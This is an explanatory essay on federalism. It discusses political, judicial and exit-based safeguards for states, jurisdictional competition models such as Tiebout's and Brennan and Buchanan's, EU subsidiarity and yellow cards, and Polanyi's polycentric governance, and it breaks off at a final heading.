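In the model, protection against the centre depends on the states all responding to the same violation. Madison had also expected the states to respond together, and ten years after the *Federalist Papers* he was able to test this. In 1798 the Federalists, who controlled Congress and the presidency, passed the Alien and Sedition Acts, which among other things made it a crime to publish "malicious" criticism of the government. Madison and Thomas Jefferson persuaded the legislatures of Virginia and Kentucky to declare the acts unconstitutional and to call on the other states for support.

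*Understanding Federalism* (Kramer 1994) describes the response. Ten legislatures told Virginia and Kentucky to mind their own business and leave the question to the Supreme Court, where every judge was a Federalist. The other four did nothing. Their shared written constitution did not give the states a common trigger, because they disagreed about whether anyone had violated it.

Madison and Jefferson changed their strategy and campaigned across the country through the opposition party they had helped to organize. The party won the elections of 1800, and they undid the damage from national office. Kramer sees this as the beginning of modern American federalism, in which parties do much of what the founders had assigned to state legislatures.

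### Representation and parties

In 1954 the law professor Herbert Wechsler argued that the states hardly need courts to protect them from the national government, because they have a large part in choosing it. Each state has two senators. States also draw House districts and set many of the rules on who may vote. The president needs a majority in the Electoral College, where votes are allotted by state. The Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning in *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), when it said it would stop striking down federal laws for intruding on the traditional functions of the states.

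Kramer finds these safeguards weak. National voting-rights law and court rulings have left the states little power over the electorate to use against Congress. State legislatures chose senators until 1913 but could not recall them during their six-year terms, so senators could often ignore instructions from home. A Senate chosen this way passed the Sedition Act, which suggests that the safeguard was unreliable even before 1913.

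Kramer also points out that representing a state's voters is different from protecting its government. A senator who wants credit for a new clinic would rather have the federal government pay for it than leave it to the governor, so the two may be rivals even when they represent the same people.

Still, Kramer agrees with Wechsler that something has kept the states strong, since most of the law that affects Americans' daily lives is state law. He argues that the states have stayed strong because state and federal politicians depend on each other. A member of Congress needs a state party's help to win elections, and a governor needs friends in Washington. Federal agencies also rely on state officials to run many programmes. Kramer returned to the argument in *Putting the Politics Back into the Political Safeguards of Federalism* (2000).

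In 1964, Riker made party structure central to his account of federalism. He thought that a federation becomes more centralized as the party that runs the national government gains control over the parties that run the units. National leaders cannot count on governors to obey them unless they can decide who runs for governor.

Bednar, Eskridge and Ferejohn (1999) argue in *A Political Theory of Federalism* that Britain had a kind of federalism in practice from about 1690 until the 1830s, although local governments had no constitutional guarantee. Landowners and merchants ran their own districts, and members of Parliament sat as independent representatives of local interests who found it hard to agree on national measures. The paper cites a comparison by the scholar Hilton Root, in which the French king's council produced more legislation in a typical four months than Parliament did in all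 thirteen years of George I's reign.

Disciplined parties then replaced the independent members over roughly fifty years. Candidates ran on national programmes and voted for them once elected, so the localities lost the protection that Parliament's disorder had given them. Parties were probably not the only cause. Railways and fast-growing industrial cities created problems that no parish could handle alone, and voters may have wanted national laws regardless of the parties. But disciplined parties made such laws much easier to pass, and nothing in the constitution prevented them.

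American parties have also become more unified since Kramer wrote. *Partisan Federalism* (2014) argues that states now check the federal government mainly because one party uses them to fight the other. The resistance may be vigorous, as recent conflicts between states and presidents suggest, but it comes from the states that the president's opponents govern.

### Courts and voters

Kramer doubts that courts can uphold the federal bargain where parties fail to. Whether a task belongs with the centre or the states depends on facts that change over time, such as whether a market has outgrown state borders. Judges have few ways to gather those facts, and precedent makes it hard for them to change course. Kramer cites a series of judicial failures, including *Dred Scott*, the 1857 decision in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could not ban slavery from the territories. *The Puzzling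 Persistence of Process-Based Federalism Theories* makes the opposing legal case that nothing in the Constitution lets judges review other limits on government while leaving out those that protect the states.

Bednar and colleagues argue that national courts are better at restraining the states than at restraining the central government, because they depend on the central government for their appointments, money and jurisdiction. Their solution is to divide power at the national level first. If the president and the two houses of the legislature often disagree, they will find it hard to act together against the states or the judges. The courts can then concentrate on keeping the states within bounds.

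Party competition gives some American states a reason to resist the centre, but when national power is united it can give the centre a reason to remove state governments, as it did in India. The Indian constitution allows the centre to dismiss a state's government if constitutional government there has broken down. In 1977 a new national government moved to dismiss nine state governments, all run by the party it had just defeated, and the Supreme Court declined to stop it. Three years later the defeated party returned to power and dismissed state governments run by its opponents.

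Bednar explains in *Credit Assignment and Federal Encroachment* why voters may reward a government for encroaching on another level's authority, though they could in principle punish it. Most voters care about results and pay little attention to which level of government was supposed to produce them. A national leader therefore needs only to meet voters' performance threshold for re-election.

In one of Bednar's examples, a politician's own work is worth 7 to the voters, interfering in someone else's is worth 4, and the threshold is 8. If the politician's own work always yields between 6.5 and 7.5, while interference is equally likely to yield anything from −2 to 10, then interference passes the threshold one time in six and the politician's own work never does. A leader heading for defeat therefore has a strong reason to gamble on interference. If the state government is competent, the leader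 may also get some of the credit for the state's work. Bednar concludes that elections protect the states reasonably well in ordinary conditions and poorly in extreme ones.

### How imperfect safeguards can work together

Each of these protections has failed at some point, yet several federations have lasted for a century or more. Bednar argues in *The Robust Federation* that a federation needs a set of safeguards with different weaknesses, and that no single one has to be reliable. She groups them into structural safeguards, such as the separation of powers, and political, judicial and popular ones. They cover different transgressions and "fail under different circumstances" (Bednar 2009). A court can deal with a violation too small to bring voters into the streets, while voters or a rival party may be able to stop a large one that the court is too weak to prevent.

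In 1994 India's Supreme Court ruled that judges could review the dismissal of a state government, and that a vote in the state assembly should normally settle whether the government still had a majority. Dismissals became much rarer. By then no single party dominated national politics, and national governments increasingly needed the support of regional parties. The ruling and the new party system reinforced each other, so it is difficult to say how much either would have achieved alone.

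Bednar's chapter *Redundancy* (2008) explains why a federation can have too many safeguards. Besides missing real violations, safeguards sometimes punish governments that have done nothing improper, and if this happens too often, members may decide that they would be better off outside the union. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a safeguard misses 40 per cent of real violations and wrongly punishes 5 per cent of legitimate acts. With four such safeguards working independently, only about 3 per cent of violations escape them all, but about 19 per cent of legitimate acts are punished by at least one.

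The safeguards need to be independent because, if the same party controls all four, they may all miss the same violations, and then the last three add nothing. The Ford School's 2026 account of Bednar's recent work, *Can federalism help overcome polarization*, makes a similar point about authoritarian rule, which depends on aligning institutions, parties and the public behind one authority. Having many centres of power makes this harder. In a 2026 lecture, *The 'Double Security' of Democracy*, Bednar claims less for federalism than Madison did. She argues that it complements democracy's other safeguards but does not by itself push a country towards democratic outcomes.

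Russia after 2000 shows how the safeguards can fail together. Vladimir Putin came to power with the strong public support that Boris Yeltsin had lacked. He removed the governors from the upper house of parliament, where they could defend their regions, and a new party loyal to him drew in most of the regional elites. At the end of 2004, with the upper house's approval, he replaced the direct election of governors with a system in which he nominated them. The Constitutional Court had ruled in 1996 that voters must elect regional leaders directly, but in 2005 it accepted the new system. Many governors did not object, since those the president chose no longer had to win elections or worry about term limits.

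## Competition between jurisdictions and the threat of exit

Courts, parties and voters can restrain a government only by confronting it. A household or firm can also leave and pay its taxes elsewhere. Economists call this exit and contrast it with voice, which covers complaining, protesting and voting. Hills's *Federalism and Public Choice* traces both terms to the economist Albert Hirschman. Federalism should make exit easier, since moving to the next state is usually less difficult than emigrating. In *Libertarianism and Federalism*, Somin, like Aranson, defends federalism partly because it lets people "vote with their feet".

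### Tiebout's model

The American economist Charles Tiebout was writing about public goods, such as parks and police patrols, rather than abuse of power. He wanted to know how a government can find out how much of these goods people want. If it taxes people according to what they say they want, they will say they want little and use the park anyway. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, accepted this for national spending but thought that local spending might be different. A family moving to the suburbs chooses among towns with different schools, beaches and taxes, and the choice reveals what it wants.

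His model has seven assumptions:

1. People can move freely to whichever community suits them best.
2. They know what every community offers and charges.
3. There are many communities to choose from.
4. Jobs tie nobody to a place.
5. One community's services neither help nor harm its neighbours.
6. Each package of services has an ideal population, at which the cost per resident is lowest.
7. Communities below that size try to attract people, those above it try to lose them, and the rest try to stay as they are.

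Tiebout illustrates his sixth assumption, that each community has an optimal size, with a town whose 13,000 residents want 500 yards of beach. If the town has only 600 yards, it cannot double in size, because 26,000 people would want 1,000. People it has no room for must settle for their next best town, so the result comes close to a market only if there are many similar towns.

In Tiebout's model, city managers have no wish to enrich themselves, but economists later extended the argument to officials who do. *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2024) summarizes their reasoning that competition drives out governments that waste money or seek excessive rents, just as it drives out inefficient firms. The comparison with firms is somewhat imperfect. Detroit lost more than 60 per cent of its residents between 1950 and its bankruptcy in 2013, but it kept its territory and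 legal powers, and no rival city replaced it.

### The revenue-maximizing state

In *The Power to Tax* (1980), Brennan and Buchanan assume a worst-case state, which they call Leviathan, that seeks the largest possible surplus for its own purposes. If R is its revenue and α is the share it must spend on public goods, the surplus is (1 − α)R. The Leviathan hypothesis is that total taxation will be lower if the power to tax is divided among many competing governments.

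In Brennan and Buchanan's extreme case, moving costs nothing and nobody prefers one place to another. A government that tries to keep any surplus immediately loses all its residents to a neighbour that keeps less, so every surplus falls to zero. Moving costs and attachment to a place weaken this discipline. If moving would cost a family 10,000 dollars and it expects to stay for ten years, its government can take roughly 1,000 dollars a year more than its services are worth before the family would gain by leaving. Brennan and Buchanan add that governments of places with sunny beaches or oil can exploit their residents most, because those residents have the most to lose by leaving.

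Brennan and Buchanan conclude that units should be numerous, because people can then leave one with a shorter, cheaper move, and because a large group of governments finds it harder to collude. They also argue that units should raise their own money. Most economists see grants from the centre as a way to help poorer regions or pay for shared benefits, but Brennan and Buchanan see a possible cartel, in which the centre collects a uniform tax and shares it out so that no unit can undercut the others.

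The centre still has to keep internal borders open, and people can escape its own taxes only by leaving the country. Brennan and Buchanan argue for competition as a way to restrain the units, so they also want strict constitutional limits on what the centre may tax.

### Comparing governments without moving

Voters can use a neighbouring government to judge their own, even if they never intend to move. Besley and Case (1992), in *Incumbent Behavior*, consider voters who see their taxes rise and cannot tell whether services have become more expensive or the governor is wasting money. If costs in the next state tend to move the same way, its taxes give them a clue. Economists call this yardstick competition.

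In the simplest version of the model, an honest governor charges what services cost and a bad one adds a fixed rent. Voters see only the total, and they remove a governor who seems less likely to be honest than a replacement. If two states have identical costs, a bad governor can hide only when the neighbour's governor is bad too. So if 70 per cent of politicians are honest, comparing the two states cuts the chance of re-electing a bad governor by 70 per cent.

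Bad governors may anticipate this. Some take less, to stay in line with the neighbours. But when costs are so high that a governor would have to give up most of the rent to be re-elected, the governor may gain more by giving up on re-election and taking the maximum at once.

Besley and Case tested whether voters judge governors' tax increases against those in neighbouring states, using data from the 48 mainland American states. One data set covered 85 elections and the state income tax owed by couples earning $40,000. The other covered 266 elections from 1962 to 1989 and the income and sales taxes collected per person. A tax increase made a governor more likely to lose office, and an equal increase in neighbouring states almost exactly cancelled the effect. The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors more than half the size of the effects. Governors also appeared to follow their neighbours,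 raising taxes by 7 to 65 cents for each extra dollar of tax in neighbouring states, depending on the data and the method.

Migration does not easily explain the election results. If angry taxpayers had moved away, the remaining voters would have been more content and less likely to vote the governor out.

Neighbouring jurisdictions may also raise taxes together because the same recession hits them all. Besley and Case tried to correct for this statistically, but Finland offered a cleaner test in 2000, when the national government raised minimum property tax rates and forced some municipalities to increase theirs. Lyytikäinen (2012), in *Tax competition among local governments*, found no evidence that nearby municipalities responded. Lyytikäinen (2024), in *Minimum Tax Rates and Tax Competition*, again found no response in business property taxes under the original system, which evened out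 differences in municipalities' tax bases. After a reform gave municipalities more reason to compete for business property, he found some signs that rates followed a neighbour's forced increase.

The Finnish results are better evidence about competition for taxpayers than about yardstick competition. Voters can learn something about costs from a neighbour's tax increase only if the neighbour chose it, and the national government had imposed these increases.

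### Market-preserving federalism

In *Second Generation Fiscal Federalism* (2007), the political scientist Barry Weingast tried to specify when competition between governments encourages growth and when it merely gives local officials more to steal. He sets out five conditions and calls a system that meets them all "market-preserving federalism."

| Condition | What happens without it | Weingast's example |
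|---|---|---|
| There are several levels of government, each with a defined scope | There is no federation | |
| Units have the main responsibility for their own economies | They cannot compete through policy | Mexico in much of the late twentieth century |
| Goods, workers and capital can cross internal borders | Units can shelter favoured firms | Trade barriers between Indian states |
| Governments must live within their budgets | Units overspend and expect a rescue | Argentina in the 1980s, Brazil in the 1990s |
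| The centre cannot change the division of authority alone | It can threaten units that go their own way | President Salinas of Mexico, who removed more than half the governors |

Earlier, *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (Weingast 1995) had credited federalism with China's growth, the rise of England in the eighteenth century, and the rise of the United States in the nineteenth and early twentieth. Weingast counts England and China as federal because local governments there had wide control over the local economy in practice. He concedes that China still had some internal trade barriers and may not have met the last condition.

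Weingast's best evidence concerns how much a government gains when its economy grows. Chinese provinces kept on average 89 per cent of each additional unit of revenue between 1981 and 1992, whereas Mexican states kept about 23 per cent in 1995. Russian cities kept about 10 per cent, because for every extra rouble they raised, the regional government cut their transfers by 90 kopecks. A mayor in that position has little reason to help a new business. But these are a handful of countries that differ in many other ways, and he acknowledges that nobody had studied the incentives systematically.

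Researchers also risk finding federalism wherever there is growth. If England counts because its localities were independent in practice, and India before the 1990s falls short because its centre was too strong, the theory needs a way to classify countries without relying on how their economies performed. The five conditions help, but people can disagree about whether a country meets them.

Ballotpedia's *Market-preserving federalism* quotes a 1997 criticism by Jonathan Rodden and Susan Rose-Ackerman, who argued that under a range of plausible conditions federal systems will not behave as Weingast predicts, and that more decentralization may then make an economy less efficient. Local politicians' goals matter a great deal, because a governor whose career depends on a few landowners or a public-sector union may prefer to protect them, even if investors go elsewhere.

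Cai and Treisman (2005), in *Does Competition for Capital Discipline Governments?*, drop the assumption, made in most models of competition, that all regions start out equally attractive. In their model, output depends on a region's natural advantages, its capital and its infrastructure, which includes courts and secure property rights as well as roads. Each government divides its budget between infrastructure and other spending, which may be public services or its own consumption.

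Opening the borders to capital has two effects on a poor region. Better infrastructure now attracts outside investors, giving the government a new reason to provide it. But local savings also leave for richer regions, and infrastructure is worth less when there is little capital to use it. In one case of Cai and Treisman's model, where a 1 per cent increase in either capital or infrastructure raises output by a third of a per cent, the second effect outweighs the first once the region has lost about 70 per cent of its capital. Its government then builds less than it would have with closed borders. Their example is the Russian republic of Buryatia, which could install fast cables and still not draw much business from Moscow.

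Competition between regions may also do harm. *State corroding federalism*, another paper by Cai and Treisman, describes regional governments in Russia, China and the United States that attracted firms by helping them evade national taxes or regulations. *Did Government Decentralization Cause China's Economic Miracle?* (2011) re-examines the main arguments for crediting decentralization with China's growth and finds none of them convincing.

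### Who can leave

Gillette (2013) observes that Tiebout's model requires people who can move easily and have little attachment to their homes apart from the public services there. Money fits this assumption better than most families do. An investor can move money in an afternoon, while a nurse may have to find a new job, sell a house and leave elderly parents behind. A company can choose where to build a factory but can't easily move it afterward, and land can't be moved at all. A government under pressure from exit may therefore shift taxes from people and assets that can leave to those that can't.

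Defenders of competition between jurisdictions usually argue that it can work without everyone being ready to move. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of more than 500 households, argues that a minority of well-informed movers can put pressure on local governments, much as a few careful shoppers keep prices down for everyone. This works if a town has to offer everyone the same schools and tax rates, but much less well if the mayor can give a special tax break to the one company that threatens to leave.

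Governments can also make leaving harder. Georgia charged labour recruiters $500 for each county where they hired workers for jobs outside the state, and the Supreme Court upheld the tax in 1900. Today, a city's building restrictions can keep out people who want to move there. The Mercatus Center's *A State and Local Federalist Relationship Must Be Market-Preserving* treats such rules as a trade barrier because they make housing expensive. China's household registration system has long limited migrants' access to schools and other services, so its provinces competed much more for investment than for ordinary workers' approval.

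More than two and a half million people had left East Germany by August 1961, many of them young and skilled. The government responded by closing the border completely and building the Berlin Wall.

### The race to the bottom

Even where people and capital can move, competition may push governments to cut taxes, regulation and benefits too far, which is known as a race to the bottom. Suppose two towns each want to charge a factory a million dollars in taxes to fund their schools. Either can win the factory by charging slightly less, so they undercut each other until neither would collect much for schools. The same logic applies to pollution rules and to help for the poor, since a state with generous benefits may lose taxpayers and attract claimants. Schragger (2019), in *Federalism, Metropolitanism, and the Problem of States*, notes that the traditional theory of federalism leaves most redistribution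 to the national government.

Adler (2013) defends competition between jurisdictions as likely to raise welfare. People also move for clean air and good schools, and firms need healthy, educated workers, so a town that lets its services decay may lose more than it gains. This reply is reasonable where a service benefits the people a town wants to attract. It is much weaker for smoke that drifts across the border, a spillover that Tiebout's fifth assumption rules out, or for disabled people whose care costs more than they pay in tax.

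Whether lower taxes are beneficial depends on how the government was using the money. In *Does tax competition tame the Leviathan?*, Brülhart and Jametti (2019) compared Swiss jurisdictions that set taxes by direct democracy, which leaves officials little room to pursue their own aims, with others that delegate more of the decision to elected representatives. Dividing an area among more jurisdictions was associated with higher taxes where citizens decided directly and lower taxes where representatives had more power. This is roughly what one would expect if competition restrains officials who would otherwise take too much, though places that choose direct democracy may differ in other ways.

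Big cities may be less exposed to the race to the bottom than the theory implies. According to Schragger, the twenty largest American city-regions produce almost 52 per cent of national output. A firm that needs to be near its customers and rivals cannot easily leave New York for a cheaper town. This gives New York more freedom to pay for services and, by Brennan and Buchanan's reasoning, to waste money.

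A national minimum can limit undercutting without ending local choice. Finland's minimum property tax rates raised revenue in the affected municipalities, and Lyytikäinen found that the increase lasted.

### Soft budget constraints

A government has little to fear from losing taxpayers if someone else will pay its bills, a situation economists call a soft budget constraint. Weingast argues that local officials in this position will overspend, subsidize failing firms and tolerate corruption, because the whole country shares the cost. Provincial debts in Argentina and state debts in Brazil contributed to very high inflation. Even without a bailout, large regular grants can weaken the link between local taxes and local spending. American local governments received 36 per cent of their general revenue from higher levels of government in 2013, according to the Mercatus Center.

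One answer is that the central government should refuse to rescue state or local governments that can't pay their debts, as it sometimes has. In the early 1840s, eight American states and the territory of Florida stopped paying their debts, and Congress declined to take on what they owed. Many states then wrote limits on borrowing into their constitutions.

A central government finds it harder to refuse a bailout when the indebted governor has allies in the national legislature or when a default would close hospitals. Weingast notes that where local leaders dominate the national parties, as in Brazil in the late 1990s, they can push the central government into paying. The political strength that protects regional governments from an overbearing centre may therefore also help them escape the discipline of competition.

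### When rulers want people to go

Exit is most useful against a government that wants something people can take with them when they leave. A city that overtaxes software companies or charges too much for licences may soon have fewer companies and collect less in fees. Likewise, a state that needs engineers risks losing them if it harasses them.

The threat of exit does not restrain a ruler who wants people to leave. James Michael Curley, four times mayor of Boston between 1914 and 1950, favoured his poor Irish supporters at the expense of richer Protestants. The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer argue that as the Protestants moved out, the city became poorer and Curley's electoral position became stronger. An extreme case is a regional majority that abuses an ethnic minority in order to drive it out.

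Moving between units of a federation offers little protection against a president who seizes control of the national courts or the army. A critic who moves from Ohio to Michigan still lives under the same president, and one who leaves the country may weaken the opposition.

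## Subsidiarity: which level should decide

Weingast's conditions for useful competition require each level of government to have a defined scope, but they don't specify which tasks each level should have. Under the principle of subsidiarity, a task should go to the smallest or lowest body that can do it adequately. A village, for example, can look after its own playground but can't run an air force.

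Subsidiarity holds that higher bodies must not take over what lower ones can do for themselves, but must help where lower ones cannot cope. The Latin *subsidium* means help, and Roman writers used it for troops held in reserve. People who want a smaller central government tend to quote only the first part of the principle. The Jesuit Social Research Institute objects that Americans have wrongly invoked subsidiarity to argue for block grants to the states and cuts in welfare.

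### From Althusius to the European Union

Endo (2001) begins his history of subsidiarity with Johannes Althusius, a German Calvinist jurist who published his *Politica* in 1603. Althusius described a state built from the bottom up, out of families, guilds, towns and provinces. According to *From Consociatio to Subsidiarity*, in the magazine American Reformer, each association kept its autonomy and delegated particular powers upward by agreement, while elected overseers called ephors kept the rulers in check.

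The Catholic version of subsidiarity came in 1931, when Mussolini was in open conflict with the Church over its youth groups. In *Quadragesimo Anno*, a letter on the social order, Pius XI (1931) called it an injustice for a higher association to take over "what lesser and subordinate organizations can do". He added that social activity should help the members of society and never absorb them.

Althusius and Pius XI differ over where authority starts. The Acton Institute, an American think tank, quotes Endo's view that the Church assumes a hierarchy in which every group has its proper place and the state stands above the rest. Endo thought Denmark and perhaps the Netherlands were closer to Althusius's bottom-up approach.

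A hierarchical reading of subsidiarity can suit an authoritarian government. In 1934 the Austrian chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss, who had shut down parliament the year before, issued a constitution that he presented as an application of the papal encyclical Quadragesimo Anno. Most of the self-governing occupational bodies it promised were never set up.

Subsidiarity entered European law with the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. The current text is Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, which the European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) quotes in full. Outside the areas where only the EU may legislate, a proposed EU action must pass two tests:

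1. **Insufficiency below.** The member states cannot sufficiently achieve the action's objectives, whether at national, regional or local level.
2. **Added value above.** Because of the action's scale or effects, the EU can achieve those objectives better.

*Survey Article* (Føllesdal 1998), a comparison of theories of subsidiarity, defines the principle slightly differently, leaving tasks with the lower units unless the centre would be more efficient or effective. Suppose a town runs its schools adequately, but a national ministry would run them a little better. On Føllesdal's definition, the schools can move to the ministry. Under a rule like Article 5(3), they stay with the town because the first test fails.

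### A polluted river and a mistreated minority

Suppose a factory in one country pollutes a river that flows into another. A treatment plant would cost 10 million euros a year, and it would save people upstream 3 million and people downstream 12 million. The upstream government answers only to its own voters, so it will not build the plant, even though the two countries together would gain 5 million a year. The downstream government has no authority over the factory. A higher body could require the plant, so the proposal seems to pass both tests easily.

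But the two governments could also make a deal, since both would be better off if the downstream one paid the other between 7 and 12 million a year. Whether they "can" solve the problem then depends on whether a treaty counts. In 1976 the countries along the Rhine signed such a treaty to reduce the salt that French potash mines were releasing into the river. The Netherlands, at the downstream end, agreed to pay about a third of the cost. Opposition in Alsace delayed French ratification, and the treaty took effect only in 1985. The EU might have been quicker, but Switzerland, where the Rhine rises, is not a member. The lowest adequate body for a river may be a commission for its whole basin.

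Even where a higher body should act, Article 5(3) allows it to do so only "in so far as" the tests require. For a river that crosses a border, the higher body might limit how dirty the water may be at the border and let the upstream country decide how to meet the limit.

Suppose a region closes the only schools that teach in a minority's language. It has the money and teachers to keep them open, but it does not want to. If "cannot" refers only to ability, the first test fails and the centre must stay out. Mississippi's registrars were able to register Black voters in 1964, so on this reading subsidiarity would have counted against the Voting Rights Act. If "cannot" includes "will not", the centre may protect the minority, but it may also step in whenever it dislikes a region's choice.

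Article 5(3) partly settles the matter, because its tests concern the objectives of the proposed action, which the proposer chooses. If the centre's objective is equal schooling for the minority, a region that refuses to provide it fails the test. This helps minorities that have support at the centre, but it also makes the tests easy to pass, since the centre can choose an objective that only it could achieve, such as giving all 27 member states the same rules.

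### Versions that disagree

According to E-IR, an online publication on international relations, Føllesdal argues that the competing conceptions have "very different implications for the allocation of authority". Their common core is that the centre has the burden of proof. The two examples show how far apart the answers can be:

| Version | Reason to move a task up | Polluted river | Mistreated minority |
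|---|---|---|---|
| Consent from below, as in Althusius | The lower bodies agree to delegate it | The upstream country must agree | The centre stays out unless the region has given it this power |
| Economic efficiency | Costs or benefits cross the lower body's borders | A body covering the whole basin decides | The centre has little reason to act if the harm stays inside the region |
| Catholic | The lower body needs help to serve its members | The higher body must help | The region must not absorb the minority's own schools and associations, and the state should support them |
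| Individual rights | People's basic interests are safer with the higher body | The level that best protects people's health decides | The centre may overrule the region |

A governor defending his state's right to run its own elections and a lawyer suing that state on behalf of Black voters could both appeal to subsidiarity. The Catholic version gives a minority's institutions some protection from the regional government, but it may also strengthen those institutions' leaders against dissenting members.

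Writers on federalism often reduce subsidiarity to the claim that governments closer to the people respond better to what they want. Drew and Grant object that this drops the principle's moral purpose, which is human dignity and the common good, and may lead to fiscal crisis and social dysfunction. The minority example gives them some support, because a regional government that closes the minority's schools may be responding very well to what most of its residents want.

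### Who decides what is sufficient

A burden of proof protects the units only if someone other than the centre decides whether the centre has met it. In the EU, the European Commission, the executive that drafts nearly all EU laws, is the first to assess whether its own proposals comply with subsidiarity. An internal but independent board checks the quality of its impact assessments, although it examined only three in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025). The proposal then goes to the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states vote. Ministers can defend their countries' powers, but on most subjects a majority can outvote those who object.

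Subsidiarity also doesn't change which powers the EU has. Føllesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli (2015) note in *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle* that a subsidiarity principle may govern how a political order distributes authority, how its members use it, or both. Article 5(3) governs how the EU uses its powers. If a proposal fails the tests, the EU can still legislate on the subject and can later try a different proposal.

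### Yellow cards

Since the Treaty of Lisbon took effect in 2009, national parliaments have been able to object formally to a draft EU law by sending a "reasoned opinion" within eight weeks of receiving it, explaining why it breaches subsidiarity. Each of the 27 member states has two votes, one for each chamber if its parliament has two, making 54 in total.

If the objections reach a third of the votes, now 18, they trigger a "yellow card". For proposals on freedom, security and justice, the threshold is a quarter, or 14 votes. The Commission must then review its proposal and give reasons for keeping, changing or withdrawing it. An "orange card" needs a majority of the votes and applies only to the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. If the Commission keeps its proposal after an orange card, either 55 per cent of the Council's members or a majority of votes cast in the European Parliament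 can stop it on grounds of subsidiarity.

By November 2025, the European Parliament counted three yellow cards and no orange ones.

| Year | Proposal | Votes against | What the Commission did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Rules on the right to strike in cross-border business | 19 (18 needed) | Withdrew it | No law |
| 2013 | A European prosecutor for fraud against the EU budget | 18 (14 needed) | Kept it | 20 countries went ahead without the others in 2017 |
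| 2016 | Equal pay for workers whom firms post temporarily to another country | 22 (19 needed) | Kept it | Became law in 2018 |

Even the one withdrawal is weak evidence that the procedure works. The Commission insisted that its strike proposal complied with subsidiarity, and said it was withdrawing the proposal for lack of support in the Parliament and the Council. The yellow card also gave reluctant countries no right to stay out of the prosecutor's office. They could do so mainly because the treaty required unanimity to create the office for the whole EU.

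Parliaments in 11 countries issued the third card. Ten of those countries were in central and eastern Europe, where firms could win contracts abroad by paying lower wages. The Commission had a good answer on subsidiarity, because posting workers to another country is cross-border by definition. The countries that stood to lose from the law were arguably using the card to object to its content.

The parliaments now object much less often. The European Commission received 84 reasoned opinions in 2013, 65 in 2016 and 14 in 2024, six of them from Sweden. IPEX, the database that the parliaments share, recorded 18 in 2025, and no proposal drew more than two. Hungary and Slovakia cast four votes between them against the proposal to end imports of Russian gas, the most against any proposal that year.

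The European Parliament blames the small number of yellow cards partly on the short deadline and a cumbersome procedure. It also reports little evidence that the Commission significantly changes its proposals in response to reasoned opinions, which may discourage parliaments from writing them. A more favourable explanation is that the Commission avoids proposals likely to provoke a card, but this is hard to test because proposals that were never made are difficult to count.

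In 2024 a conference of the parliaments' European affairs committees recommended allowing ten weeks and lowering the yellow-card threshold to a quarter of the votes. According to Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*, the Commission opposes the lower threshold. That threshold would have made no difference in 2024 or 2025. The most contested proposal in the Commission's 2024 figures, on how to calculate companies' taxable income, drew only six votes.

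### The courts

The Court of Justice of the European Union can annul a law that breaches subsidiarity, but it had never done so by the time the first case from a national parliament reached it in 2024. Its 1996 ruling on the Working Time Directive helps explain why. Britain had argued that the EU did not need to set limits on working hours. The Court replied that once the Council had decided to harmonize the rules, EU-wide action necessarily followed. By that reasoning, a decision to harmonize is almost enough to pass the subsidiarity tests.

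Germany's Constitutional Court has been stricter with its own federal government. In some fields the federal government may legislate only if national rules are necessary, for instance to secure equivalent living conditions. The court used to leave that judgment largely to federal lawmakers, but a 1994 constitutional amendment tightened the wording and required the court to decide such disputes. The court then struck down a federal ban on university tuition fees in 2005 and a federal childcare allowance in 2015. Judges can evidently apply such a test, although a 2006 amendment exempted many fields from it.

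In the 2024 case, a minority of members of the French National Assembly asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul an EU asylum law that requires member states to support countries under migratory pressure, partly through a system for relocating asylum seekers. The Court's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-553/24* (2026) summarizes Advocate General Ćapeta's advice of 4 June 2026 to dismiss the case. In her view, only one of the Assembly's five claims concerned subsidiarity, and the EU had given sound reasons for acting on a problem that crosses borders.

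Ćapeta also argued that harmonization should be only a means to some other goal, and that EU institutions should have to give reasons specific to each law for acting at EU level. Such a requirement would close the loophole that the 1996 ruling left. Her opinion does not bind the judges, who were beginning their deliberations when she gave it.

A duty to give reasons can lead a court to strike down a law. In October 2024 the Court annulled an EU rule that made haulage companies bring their lorries back to base every eight weeks. It did so because the Parliament and the Council could not show that they had had enough information to judge whether the rule was proportionate, meaning that it went no further than necessary. The Court did not decide whether it was. Proportionality is a separate principle from subsidiarity, but if the Court applied the same approach to subsidiarity, it could strike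 down a law simply because the EU had not seriously examined whether the member states could manage without it. The Court would not have to work out which level of government is best at the task.

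## Polycentric governance: many centres with overlapping powers

A task such as policing has parts that suit different bodies. A small town can run its own patrols, while a murder investigation may need a laboratory that only a larger government can afford. People who apply subsidiarity usually look for the one level of government that should handle a task, whereas supporters of polycentric governance think that several independent bodies can serve the same area at once, under shared rules, and often do so better than one big body would. This might also make power harder to abuse, since someone who controls one body still has to deal with the others.

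### Polanyi's framework of rods

The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who began writing about society in the 1930s because Soviet attempts to direct science from above alarmed him. Club Troppo's *Markets as 'causal spread'* (2020) describes an example from his book *The Logic of Liberty* (1951). When a weight is hung from a framework of straight rods joined at their ends, every joint shifts a little until the framework settles. The result is very hard to calculate all at once, because the stress on each rod depends on all the others. But you can approximate it by working on one joint at a time, treating the rest as fixed, and repeating the process for all the joints until little changes.

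Polanyi thought that scientists coordinate in much the same way. Each adjusts their own work to what colleagues have found, and nobody directs the whole. According to *Polycentricity* (Aligica and Tarko, 2012), Polanyi believed this works because scientists share an ideal, the truth, which no authority could turn into a set of orders.

The economist Paul Frijters, commenting on the Club Troppo post, objected that social systems do react to change, but not always for the better. This is a fair criticism of the analogy. Firms that adjust to one another's prices may end up forming a cartel, and local officials may learn from their neighbours how large a bribe they can get away with.

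### The case against Gargantua

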